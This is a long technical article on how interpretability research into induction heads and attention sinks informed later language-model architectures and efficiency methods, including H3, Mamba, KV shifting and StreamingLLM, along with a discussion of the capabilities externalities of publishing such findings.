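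Anthropic's researchers measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. A model that makes good use of context predicts the later token better. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15. It then grew to about 0.4, mostly between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the right token, on average (geometric mean), about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

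Induction heads formed in the same period, and the change was large enough to leave a visible bump in the training loss. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning. The change in the models' predictions also matched what induction heads would cause. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, models that had gone through the change were better at completing "The Dursleys", which had already appeared. They were worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

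This coincidence does not show that the heads cause the improvement. Models might learn at that moment to combine layers in general, which would make many circuits possible at once. For the larger models, the researchers also had only 14 or 15 snapshots from all of training, so changes that happened at different times could appear simultaneous.

Removing heads gives more direct evidence. Olsson and colleagues ran their small models once to record where every head attended, then again with one head's output set to zero and all the attention patterns kept as recorded. In the models without MLPs, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. In the models with MLPs, removing induction heads also reduced in-context learning, but the result was harder to interpret because an MLP may depend on several heads together.

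Olsson and colleagues did not run these tests on their large models, which have more heads to remove and need more compute per run. They estimated that the compute for a full set of tests grows with the 1.33rd power of model size, so a model ten times as large would need about 21 times as much. They instead found individual heads in a large model that copied random sequences and also did something more abstract, such as attending to the matching word in a translation. These examples make a broad role for induction heads plausible, but do not show how large it is. The researchers rated their evidence that induction heads perform most in-context learning as strong for small models without MLPs, but only correlational for large ones.

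Their score is also a poor measure of how capable a model is. After the abrupt change, it was about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters. The larger model predicted every token better, but it gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens of a text, which the score leaves out. Removing most other heads raised the score, apparently because this made ordinary prediction worse and left more for the context to improve.

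### The smeared key

For the circuit to work, the key at "Byron" has to contain information about "Ada". A standard transformer uses an extra head in an earlier layer to put it there. Olsson and colleagues supplied the information directly, by mixing each key with the key of the previous token:

k′ⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

Each head has its own trainable number α, which the function σ converts into a fraction between 0 and 1. If the fraction is near 1, the head works as usual. If it is near 0, "Byron" has the key of "Ada" but keeps its own value, so a query for "Ada" matches "Byron" within a single layer. With 12 heads in a layer, the change adds only 12 numbers per layer.

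If the explanation of the circuit is right, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the abrupt change, and deeper ones should go through it earlier than usual. Olsson and colleagues trained one-layer and two-layer models with smeared keys, each alongside an otherwise identical standard model, and both predictions held. This is stronger evidence for a causal role for induction heads than the timing alone, because the researchers changed the architecture. But a smeared key lets any head take account of the previous token, so it could help with more than induction.

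The finding clearly guided this design. The researchers learned from it which information a one-layer model lacked, which vector should carry it and how far to shift it. Hobbhahn and Chan rate the discovery of another circuit as very low-risk to publish, but in this case a circuit led directly to a new architecture in the same paper. The paper included the formula, so any developer could have tried it from March 2022.

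Olsson and colleagues tested smeared keys only in models with at most two layers and drew no conclusion about overall performance. Their results do not show that smeared keys improve large models, which was not their aim. Deeper models form induction heads without smeared keys, and the largest do so within roughly the first 1 to 2% of training. If smeared keys only made the heads form sooner, the benefit would be small. It could be larger if the change also freed heads and space in the residual stream for other computations.

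The time an induction head takes to emerge might also grow with the length of the training texts. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified transformer learning a minimal version of the task and found that this time grows with the square of the context length. Nobody has shown that this holds for a large model trained on ordinary text.

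### What else drives in-context learning

Most researchers use "in-context learning" more narrowly than Olsson and colleagues did, to mean few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples of a task. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a model should answer "late", which it cannot copy from the prompt.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task, such as "give the opposite". To identify function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts for the same task. If the replacement made the right answer more likely, the head carried information about the task.

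They then disabled up to 20% of the heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The two types of head tend to score fairly high on each other's tests, so when the researchers disabled one type, they spared the strongest heads of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, whereas disabling function-vector heads reduced it badly. On the score that Olsson and colleagues used, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in most of the larger models, though the difference shrank as model size increased. Much of the apparent contradiction between the two studies arises because they measured different things.

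Yin and Steinhardt also noticed that many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training. They suggested that learning induction might help a model develop function-vector heads. If so, induction would still be important even if the finished model no longer relied on it for few-shot tasks.

In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training a one-billion-parameter model in a way that did little to reward induction. They ignored its errors wherever it could have predicted the next token by copying what followed an earlier identical pair of tokens. These positions made up 31.7% of the training text. By the end of training, the model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than a standard model's. Only one of its heads ever matched patterns strongly, compared with 12 in the standard model. When they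 instead ignored errors at the same number of randomly chosen positions, a control model still learned to copy.

Few-shot learning still developed in the model trained without copying. On 34 tasks whose answers had to be generated and not copied, its average accuracy was 19.5%, against 20.6% for the standard model. When the researchers removed examples that happened to share the right answer, it did better than the standard model, at 22.1% against 15.1%. Accuracy was low for both models, and the main comparison used a single training run for each, although a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results. The experiment shows that few-shot learning can develop without the abrupt change that Olsson and colleagues had linked to it, but it does not rule out every role for induction, because the model retained some copying ability.

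Copying remains very useful for predicting text. Early in training, after 5,000 steps, the model trained without it had a loss of 3.76 on ordinary text, against 2.67 for the standard model (perplexities of about 43 and 14). Induction heads account for somewhat less than the full gap, because the unusual training also taught the model to avoid repetition. Still, a developer who wants a lower loss has more reason to improve induction than one who wants better few-shot learning.

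Other work has widened the idea of an induction head. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes heads that copy the meaning of a whole word instead of its individual tokens. These heads support word-by-word translation. When the researchers disabled the ordinary induction heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly. The translation head that Olsson and colleagues described may have been one of these word-level heads. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) shows mathematically that the original circuit can do more than exact matching. When its attention is less sharply focused, it combines evidence from longer and shorter matches. Older language models used a similar method for phrases that were too rare in their training data to give reliable counts.

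Later removal tests suggest that induction heads play a limited role. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) found that removing strong induction heads damaged a model's recall of items in order more than removing random heads did. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that removing only the strongest induction head significantly reduced copying in three small models, but had a weak or undetectable effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP in the same layer did as much damage or more, so even simple copying may depend on much more than the two heads in the textbook circuit.

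According to *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026), some function-vector heads support the right answer and others oppose it, and the same head can support it on one task and oppose it on another. How much a model relies on each type of head depends on its architecture. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) examined models that gain layers during training or run the same layers repeatedly. These models relied more on induction heads than a standard model did, but in all of them, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did.

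### Later designs that build in the shift

In *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) at the Chinese AI company Baichuan went further than Olsson and colleagues by asking how a single layer could do the work of the two-head circuit. In their design, each head mixes the current token's key with the previous token's, as a smeared key does, and mixes the values in the same way. This adds four trainable numbers per head and very little computation. In a test on random sequences, a one-layer model with this change learned induction faster than a standard two-layer model, while a standard one-layer model struggled to learn it.

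They then trained full language models on the company's private data. A model with 2.9 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens, averaged 38.6 on eight benchmarks with the change and 36.5 without it. The modified model had already reached 36.5 after 340 billion tokens, about a third less data, although benchmark scores fluctuate during training and the researchers ran most experiments only once. At 19 billion parameters, the scores after 200 billion tokens were 38.8 with the change and 38.1 without it. In a separate test with 1.5 billion parameters, the modified model had lower training loss in all five repeated runs.

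The researchers say an interpretability finding guided this capabilities insight. It is less clear that better induction caused the gain. In the 2.9-billion-parameter model, only 17 of the 128 key-value pairs had the arrangement that induction needs, in which the key draws more on the previous token and the value draws more on the current one. In 102 pairs, the key and value both drew more on the same token. The model may have benefited mainly from an easy way to mix neighbouring tokens, in which case an incomplete theory of in-context learning still led to a useful design.

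Other engineers have reached similar designs from different starting points. *KV Shifting Attention* notes that earlier networks for images, video, speech and text also combined neighbouring information. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes changes that helped set records in a public contest to train a small language model quickly. One change passes each token's information forward by one position, because several heads in a transformer often end up attending only to the previous token, which wastes attention. That reasoning relies on knowing what these heads do, but not on knowing the rest of the induction circuit.

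*Physics of Language Models* (2025) starts from the same inefficiency and introduces Canon layers, which typically mix information from a window of four tokens. Even fixed random mixing weights improved performance noticeably. The paper says residual connections inspired the design, but the layers run on software from H3, the architecture that had worried Hobbhahn and Chan. A follow-up, *Physics of Language Models* (2026), ranks this mixing, which takes little compute, among the most important components of an architecture. An optimised version made a training step up to 2% faster or a few per cent slower, depending on where engineers put the layers.

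*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) goes beyond the shift by giving a model a separate component for copying. Its models with 1.7 billion parameters copied random sequences better than standard models but had only 4 induction heads, while the standard models had 13 to 15. The lower count suggests that the new component took over work that induction heads do in standard models, but it does not show that research on induction heads inspired the component.

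Developers would probably have found a way to mix information from nearby tokens that takes little compute even without knowing about the induction circuit, since several groups developed such methods in different ways. Anthropic's work gave them a precise reason to try it and a working formula in 2022, two years before Baichuan tested a similar change at scale.

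## How tests of recall shaped alternatives to the transformer

Research on induction heads also influenced models that use little or no attention. This is the best-documented case of an interpretability finding leading to a new architecture. In 2022, Stanford researchers who wanted a language model that could handle long texts with less computation found that the leading candidates were bad at the kind of lookup induction heads perform. They used that lookup as a test while designing a new architecture, H3, and later teams refined both the test and the design.

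### The cost of attention and the fixed-size alternative

An attention head makes N(N + 1)/2 comparisons to read a text of N tokens. That is about 500,000 for a text of 1,000 tokens and about 5 billion, or 10,000 times as many, for one of 100,000. The memory needed to store keys and values also grows with the length of the text. Gu and Dao (2023) argue in *Mamba* that attention is both effective and inefficient because it does not compress the text at all.

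A recurrent model instead keeps a state of fixed size and updates it at every token. Generating the 100,000th token then takes no more time or memory than generating the tenth. State-space models are a recent family of recurrent models. In a simple version, the state *s* and the output *y* at position *i* are

sᵢ = A sᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ

yᵢ = C sᵢ

where *u* is the input and training sets the matrices *A*, *B* and *C*. Suppose the state is a single number, with A = 0.9 and B = C = 1. The output is then

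yᵢ = uᵢ + 0.9 uᵢ₋₁ + 0.81 uᵢ₋₂ + …

A sum like this, whose weights depend only on distance, is a convolution. The fast Fourier transform can compute it for a text of N tokens in a number of steps that grows as N log N. Going from 1,000 tokens to 100,000 then takes about 167 times as much work, compared with 10,000 times if the work grew as N². Developers can therefore train the model on all positions in parallel and switch to the step-by-step form when it generates text.

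The fixed weights are also a weakness. In this example, a token ten positions back keeps about 35% of its original strength, whatever the token is. To continue "Ada Byron wrote and Ada" with "Byron", a model must give "Byron" extra weight because it came right after the earlier "Ada". Weights that depend only on distance cannot do that for every text.

### H3 and the two missing abilities

State-space models did well on audio and time series but trailed transformers on language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two artificial tasks to find out whether the models lacked some ability or whether transformers were ahead because developers had spent far more effort tuning them. In the induction-head task, a special marker appears somewhere in a sequence of 30 tokens and again at the end, and the model has to name the token that followed it the first time. In associative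 recall, the model reads pairs of keys and values and then has to give the value for one of the keys. For example, after "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", the right answer is 2.

The researchers trained small two-layer models on these tasks. They also trained 12-layer models with about 125 million parameters on 50 billion tokens of web text, to see whether the scores were relevant to real language.

| Model | Induction-head task (%) | Associative recall (%) | Perplexity on web text |
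| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S4D (state-space) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |

Random guessing would score 5% on the first task and 25% on the second. From the failures of the two older designs, Fu and colleagues inferred that state-space models lacked two abilities: remembering a token that came after a particular event, and comparing tokens at different positions. They designed the H3 layer to supply both. It computes queries, keys and values as attention does, then combines them as

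output = Q ⊙ Diag(Shift(K) ⊙ V)

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Shift is a state-space model that holds the last few inputs, and in the simplest case it just delays its input by one position. Diag is a second state-space model that can hold information for the rest of the text.

Suppose one part of the layer handles only the key "a" in the sequence above. At "2", the delayed key is nonzero because the previous token was "a", so the multiplication lets the value of "2" into Diag. At "4", "3" and "1", the delayed key is zero and nothing enters. At the final "a", the query is nonzero and lets the stored value out. Shift makes information about "a" available at the position of "2", as do the first head in the induction circuit and a smeared key.

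On web text, H3 came within 0.4 points of the transformer, while the older designs, Gated State Spaces and S4D, were 3.4 and 4.3 points behind. The tests were still an imperfect guide, because Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both but predicted web text better.

Fu and colleagues also built hybrids that kept attention in two of the 12 layers. The H3 hybrid reached a perplexity of 19.6, one point better than the transformer, and a Gated State Spaces hybrid with two attention layers reached 19.8. H3 beat Gated State Spaces by 3 points when neither used attention but by only 0.2 when both did, so two attention layers provided most of what the H3 layer had been designed to add.

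The largest hybrid had 2.7 billion parameters. On the Pile, a public collection of text, its perplexity was 5.4, against 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size. It also averaged 56.8% on a set of language-understanding tests, against GPT-Neo's 54.6%. A different team had trained GPT-Neo, so part of the difference may come from the training recipe. The gain in speed is clearer. After a prompt of 1,536 tokens, a hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated 1,240 tokens per second, compared with 520 for a similar transformer.

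Fu and colleagues write that Anthropic's paper on induction heads inspired their artificial tasks. Their appendix sketches how two attention layers can solve associative recall, closely following Anthropic's two-head circuit. But they credit the associative recall task to a 2016 paper on recurrent networks, and their layer's overall form comes from linear attention, an earlier method that replaces the comparison of all pairs of tokens with running sums. Training billion-parameter versions also depended on a faster way to compute convolutions on graphics chips, which is unrelated to interpretability.

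### Hyena and Mamba

Associative recall with only ten possible tokens shows whether a model can do a lookup, but reveals little about how well it does so. Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) therefore used longer sequences and larger vocabularies in *Hyena Hierarchy*, and added tasks such as counting and arithmetic. They describe the whole set of tasks as grounded in mechanistic interpretability, and used recall scores to choose between several ways of building a long convolution.

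The resulting layer, Hyena, alternates convolutions with multiplications, and H3 is a special case with two rounds. A small network generates the convolution's weights from the position, so the number of parameters does not grow with the length of the text. In a recall test with sequences of 131,000 tokens, a two-layer Hyena model scored 97.2% and H3 scored 0.6%. A transformer scored 32.4% at 30,000 tokens and ran out of memory at 131,000. Attention can represent the solution at any length, so the transformer probably scored low because it is difficult to train on such long sequences.

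On ordinary text the difference was much smaller. With 355 million parameters and 15 billion training tokens, Hyena had a perplexity of 9.2 and a transformer had 9.1. Hyena needed about 18% less training compute. An optimised version of attention was faster than Hyena until sequences reached between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, but at 64,000 tokens Hyena was 100 times as fast.

Gu and Dao doubted that multiplication was enough. It acts on each position separately, so it cannot change how information moves along the text. In Mamba, they instead let *B*, *C* and the rate at which the state fades depend on the current token. In the simplest case the update becomes

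sᵢ = (1 − gᵢ) sᵢ₋₁ + gᵢ uᵢ

where the model computes *gᵢ*, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. If *gᵢ* is 0 for a filler word such as "um", the word leaves the state unchanged. If it is 1, the new token replaces everything in the state. Gu and Dao call this selection. It rules out the convolution shortcut, because the weights no longer depend only on distance, so they wrote an algorithm that keeps the state in a graphics chip's fastest memory and computes the recurrence there.

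Two artificial tasks guided the design of Mamba. In selective copying, the model has to reproduce certain tokens scattered at random among irrelevant ones. A plain network got 18.3% right with a standard state-space layer and 97.0% with a selective one, while H3 got 57.0%. For the other task, induction, Gu and Dao trained two-layer models on sequences of 256 tokens and tested them on longer ones. Mamba made no mistakes even at 1,048,576 tokens, about 4,000 times the training length, while no other design worked beyond twice the training length. Gu and Dao could not test attention beyond 16,384 tokens because of memory limits.

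Mamba also did well on language. A model with about 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size, and Mamba generated text about five times as fast as transformers of similar size. This result is more valuable to developers than H3, but interpretability contributed less to it. The selective copying task came from earlier research on recurrent networks, and Gu and Dao show that the gates in such networks are a special case of selection. However, the basic structure of Mamba's layers comes from H3.

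Mamba scored perfectly on the induction test, which used 16 possible tokens and a single lookup, but it was still not as good as a transformer at recall. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, a 2026 analysis of Mamba's internal states, found that Mamba needs longer contexts than transformers before induction emerges. The ranking of designs also depends on the details of the test. Gu and Dao found H3 and Hyena about equally good at induction, but Poli and colleagues had found Hyena far better at recall.

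### Recall in ordinary text

By 2023, several attention-free designs could get perfect scores on the original recall tests but still predicted text worse than transformers. To find out why, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, trained 17 models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They singled out tokens that a model could predict by recall. Each was the second token of a pair that had already appeared in the same text but had appeared at most 1,250 times in the training data, so the model was unlikely to have memorized the pair.

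Such tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the average gap between attention and the alternatives. Their share of the gap ranged from about 40% for a model built only from convolutions to 100% for RWKV, a recurrent language model. On these tokens, a transformer with 70 million parameters did better than a Hyena model 20 times its size. The weakness persisted in public models with up to 7 billion parameters, where RWKV's recall fell sharply as the number of lookups grew, unlike that of attention models.

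The earlier tests had not revealed this because they involved one lookup, at a fixed position, from a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens. Ordinary text requires many lookups at varying distances from a vocabulary of thousands. Arora and colleagues designed a harder task to reflect this, called multi-query associative recall. A two-layer transformer solved it at every length they tried, up to 512 tokens, with vectors of only 64 numbers. H3, Hyena and RWKV needed vectors that grew at least in proportion to the length of the sequence. The proof that H3 can perform recall hints at the difficulty, since it uses a separate head for each of four keys.

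To test the diagnosis, the researchers built a simple convolutional model, BaseConv, and added attention to three of its layers. In some versions, they applied attention only to selected tokens. The table gives perplexities for models with about 360 million parameters.

| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| H3 | 10.38 | 4.81 | 11.00 |
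| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| RWKV | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |
| BaseConv | 11.01 | 5.98 | 11.52 |
| BaseConv, attention at random tokens | 12.94 | 6.17 | 13.62 |
| BaseConv, attention at repeated tokens | 9.54 | 2.35 | 10.50 |
| BaseConv, full attention in three layers | 8.59 | 1.95 | 8.91 |

A perplexity of 1.98 means the transformer gave the right token a probability of about 51% on average (geometric mean), and H3's 4.81 corresponds to about 21%. Adding attention at repeated tokens brought BaseConv almost level with the transformer, while adding it at random tokens made BaseConv worse. This is good evidence that recall was what the attention-free models lacked. A version that learned where to apply attention did nearly as well, with a perplexity of 9.59. This matters because a practical model cannot depend on a hand-written rule for every kind of recall.

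Recall explains why attention-free models fell behind transformers, but not why the hybrid in the last row overtook one. With full attention in only three layers, the hybrid beat the transformer by 0.85 points and used 18% less compute. The two were almost equal on recall tokens, so nearly all of the hybrid's advantage came from the other tokens.

The tests also became a general design tool. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024) proposes six artificial tasks for screening new designs: three kinds of recall, selective copying, compression and memorisation. It then compares the results with how well the designs perform as they get larger. If the small tasks predict performance at larger sizes, a developer can discard bad designs before paying for a long training run. Hobbhahn and Chan described this kind of help with trial and error.

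Researchers still use the induction test. *Context-Selective State Space Models* (2025) includes a version in which the model must recall a sequence of several symbols. *Geometric SSM* (2025) makes the trigger several tokens long, which is hard for Mamba because its selection mechanism depends only on the current token. H3's Shift is also still used, in a more general form. Gu and Dao describe the Shift as an ordinary local convolution, and Canon layers also use local convolutions to mix neighbouring tokens.

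### How much of the credit belongs to interpretability

Interpretability guided the design of H3, because the researchers chose their tests before they designed the layer and used failures on those tests to decide what it needed. But the central test, associative recall, is much older than the induction head. Arora and colleagues trace it to work from 1969 and to the Hopfield network of 1982, which was designed to retrieve stored patterns from partial cues. Researchers tested recurrent networks on nearly the same task in 2014 and 2016.

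Anthropic added a reason to think the task mattered for language models. Fu and colleagues relied on a strong version of Anthropic's claim, that the ability to solve variants of these tasks accounts for most in-context learning. Later experiments weakened that claim for few-shot learning, but the test was still useful because copying repeated names and phrases lowers a model's loss.

The components also had origins that predate Anthropic's paper on induction heads. Language models that combined convolutions with multiplicative gates date from 2017. Poli and colleagues describe a 2021 model, the Attention-Free Transformer, one version of which used gating and a single convolution. They also cite RWKV with a 2021 date.

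Much of this work may also not count as mechanistic interpretability. The H3, Hyena and Mamba teams mainly tested what their models could do and did not examine how the models did it internally. The most informative step in *Zoology* was sorting a model's errors by type, which engineers do routinely. Under the narrow technical definition, Anthropic's original analysis of transformers counts as interpretability, but most of what followed is ordinary architecture research with well-chosen tests.

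The researchers who developed these alternatives would probably have noticed the recall problem without Anthropic's help. Christopher Ré of Stanford co-wrote the H3, Hyena and *Zoology* papers, and Tri Dao co-wrote the H3, Hyena and Mamba papers. Ré and Albert Gu, who wrote the Mamba paper with Dao, had already published S4, an influential state-space model, in 2021. The group was trying to make such models work on language, and its field had used recall tests for years. Anthropic's research may have saved them months, but there is little reason to think it saved them many years.

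The forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* treated H3 as the first real example of a danger that had been mostly theoretical: that understanding a system can help people build a better one. Its author did not expect H3 or Hyena to bring advanced AI much closer and doubted that such designs would replace the best models. But the example made the author take the risks of publication more seriously.

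One commenter on the post blamed the breadth of Anthropic's research, arguing that it sought to understand transformers in general and that general knowledge is easiest to use for capabilities. The commenter recommended studying something more specific to safety, such as how a model represents its values. Another participant replied that researchers who want a thorough understanding of models have a different goal, and that critics should not judge them by whether they produce safety methods along the way. H3 gives the first commenter some support, since a finding about how models copy text has no obvious connection to whether a model's aims are safe. It does not show that narrower research would have found anything useful.

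A third participant questioned the assumption that a finding always helps the easier problem more. A problem may be easy because it has many solutions, in which case one more adds little, while a single workable approach to a hard problem may help a lot. Recall was the kind of problem that has many solutions. Delayed keys, selection and a few layers of attention all improved it, and a developer who had never heard of induction heads could have found any of them.

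Mamba, which appeared after the post, strengthened the case that these designs could compete. But the H3, Hyena and Mamba papers cannot settle Chan's doubts about whether such advances last as models grow, because none reports training a new model with much more than 3 billion parameters.

Mamba also fits Payor's worry about new networks that nobody understands. It has no attention heads, so methods that read attention patterns do not carry over directly. Interpretability researchers have had to develop new methods for it, such as those in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*.

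### Architectures changed to be easier to understand

Interpretability researchers have also changed architectures for their own purposes. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no such change that had also made a network more capable, but two projects have come close.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to make a transformer's neurons easier to interpret by replacing the nonlinear function in its MLPs. The new function is

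SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

where softmax converts a layer's activations into positive fractions that add up to one. Suppose a layer has three neurons with inputs of 3, 1 and 0. The fractions are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the outputs are about 2.5, 0.1 and 0. If all three inputs are 2, each output is only about 0.7. The function therefore favours one strongly active neuron over several moderately active ones, which discourages the network from spreading a feature across many neurons.

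The Anthropic researchers had people judge neurons without knowing which model they came from. In the models with the new function, a substantially larger fraction of neurons appeared to respond to something a person could describe. The function alone made performance worse, according to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary on LessWrong, but Anthropic's *Softmax Linear Units* reports "little to no cost to ML performance" for the final design. A developer who cares only about capabilities therefore has no reason to adopt it.

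OpenAI went much further in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), training transformers in which most weights had to be zero, so that each part of the network connected to only a few others. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could perform a given simple task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense transformers with a similar training loss. When the researchers removed only a task's circuit, performance on that task collapsed, which confirms that the network was using it.

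The remaining weights are also easier to interpret individually. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested single weights in several models and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones had a recognisable function, far more than in dense models. But weight-sparse models perform worse, keeping only "some language modeling capability", and the paper presents them as a way to develop methods until researchers can interpret dense models in the same way.

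OpenAI compared sparse and dense models at equal loss, which shows how much easier the sparse model is to understand but not how much compute it takes to reach that loss. Graphics chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers, so a sparse model, in which most weights are zero, does not automatically run faster. It also has to be larger to do the same work. This kind of sparsity is therefore unlikely to attract developers who want a cheaper model.

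OpenAI's researchers also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with simple linear maps called bridges that convert the internal activity of one into that of the other. They trained the pair so that a mixture of sparse and dense layers still predicts text well. If the method works for large models, a developer could keep selling the efficient dense model and study the more readable sparse one to learn about the dense model's strengths and faults.

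## How findings about attention heads made models cheaper to run

Most developers have kept attention in at least some layers and looked for ways to make it cheaper to run. Research on what individual heads do has helped, and some of the results are now part of widely used models. Much of this research came from engineers who wanted to save memory rather than explain neural networks.

### The memory cost of earlier tokens

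Engineers call a transformer's store of earlier keys and values the KV cache. Its size in bytes, as *RACE* (2026) sets it out, is

B × L × S × H × (dₖ + dᵥ) × b

where *B* is the number of texts the model handles at once, *L* the number of layers, *S* the number of tokens in each text and *H* the number of key-value heads per layer. A key has dₖ numbers, a value has dᵥ, and each number takes *b* bytes. Meta's open model Llama-3-8B has 32 layers with 8 key-value heads each, and its keys and values each have 128 two-byte numbers. One token therefore takes 32 × 8 × 256 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, and a text of 1,048,576 tokens takes 137 gigabytes. The model's weights take only about 16, and a large graphics chip of the kind many researchers use has 80.

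The cache also limits speed, because the chip has to read it again for every new token. Developers can shrink it without knowing what the heads do. In Llama-3-8B, four query heads share each key-value head, which cuts the cache to a quarter of what the older Llama-2-7B needs. Developers can also quantize the cache, storing each number with fewer bits. Knowing what the heads do helps when developers want to discard some tokens from the cache and have to decide which ones, and for which heads.

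### Attention sinks

The simplest way to limit the cache is to keep only the most recent tokens. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a book of 65,000 tokens. With the latest 1,024 tokens in its cache, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158, which means its predictions were useless. Keeping the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020 instead reduced perplexity to 5.40.

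The first four tokens of a book contain almost nothing that helps to predict its later pages. Their importance to the model comes from softmax, the function that converts a head's scores into weights. Suppose a head can see five tokens and none of them is relevant. Each gets 20% of the attention whether all five score 0 or all five score −10, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The head would therefore add an irrelevant mixture of values to the residual stream.

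Models learn during training to avoid this by putting most of the head's attention on one token. If the first of five tokens scores 5 and the others score 0, the first gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 4), or about 97%, of the attention. If its value vector is also close to zero, the head adds almost nothing. Xiao and his colleagues named such a token an attention sink. The first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it. If the cache drops it, the other four tokens' share rises from 2.6% to 100%. The head's irrelevant output becomes 38 times as strong, and the model fails when this happens in many heads at once.

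The researchers replaced the first four tokens with line breaks to test whether the tokens' position mattered rather than their meaning. Perplexity was 5.60, nearly as good as with the original tokens. Models differed in how much they depended on their attention sinks. Removing the first tokens raised Falcon-7B's perplexity only from 12.1 to 17.9.

The fix, StreamingLLM, keeps the first four tokens in the cache permanently and fills the rest with the most recent tokens. It needs no retraining, and several families of models stayed stable over 4 million tokens. On a continuous stream of easy science questions, a Llama-2 chat model with 70 billion parameters answered 91.4% correctly, compared with 0.1% when it kept only recent tokens. StreamingLLM was up to 22.2 times as fast per token as the only other method with acceptable quality, which recomputed the keys and values of all recent tokens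 at every step. This speedup is relative to that method, not to ordinary attention. The model still cannot use anything the cache has dropped.

The finding guided the fix, but the research began as an engineering problem. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* says the project started during a 2023 summer internship at Meta, where the task was to make a model handle longer conversations. The intern plotted attention patterns only after the simple method failed. The team, from MIT, Meta, Carnegie Mellon and NVIDIA, identified what the first tokens do and tested the explanation by changing them. They did not trace how a model produces an attention sink, so the study is a borderline case of mechanistic interpretability.

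Other people were close to the same discovery. Researchers had already seen heads in BERT, an earlier language model, attend heavily to punctuation, and had suggested that this let a head do nothing. Evan Miller, whom Xiao and his colleagues cite, had proposed changing softmax so that a head could abstain. Engineers trying to quantize models had run into the problem too. An engineer could have found by trial and error that keeping a few early tokens works, so the explanation probably saved months at most. Companies adopted the method quickly. Intel added it to its software in October 2023, and NVIDIA did the same in January 2024.

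### How a model produces a sink

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that a few numbers in the residual stream can be up to 100,000 times as large as the others, and that attention concentrates on the tokens where they occur. These numbers hardly change with the input and act as a constant that the model adds to its computations. When the researchers trained a GPT-2 model with an extra key and value in each head to supply such a constant, most of the attention went to the extra vectors.

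*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes the steps in between. A few early MLPs greatly amplify certain tokens, and the residual stream carries the resulting huge values to later layers. The rescaling step before each attention module then turns all such tokens into nearly the same vector, whatever the text. Their keys are therefore nearly constant, and a head can learn queries that match them. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) studied the smallest GPT-2 model and identified a different contributor, a constant that the model adds to every query. Setting it to zero nearly removed the sink.

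These two studies are mechanistic interpretability in the narrow sense, but they explained StreamingLLM more than two years after it appeared. Researchers still disagree about what causes sinks. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) argues that they result from massive activations, not from softmax. But MIT HAN Lab points to experiments in which models never formed sinks if their attention weights did not have to add up to one. Both may be right, since softmax could create the need for a sink while massive activations determine which token serves as one.

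### Sinks as part of the design

If a model needs somewhere to put unused attention, a developer can supply it. One way is to add a term to the denominator of softmax:

weight of token *j* = exp(aⱼ) / (exp(s) + Σₖ exp(aₖ))

Here aⱼ is the token's score and *s* is the score of a sink that has no value vector. Miller's proposal corresponds to s = 0. If five irrelevant tokens all score −5, they now get about 3% of the attention between them, and the rest goes to the sink, which adds nothing to the output.

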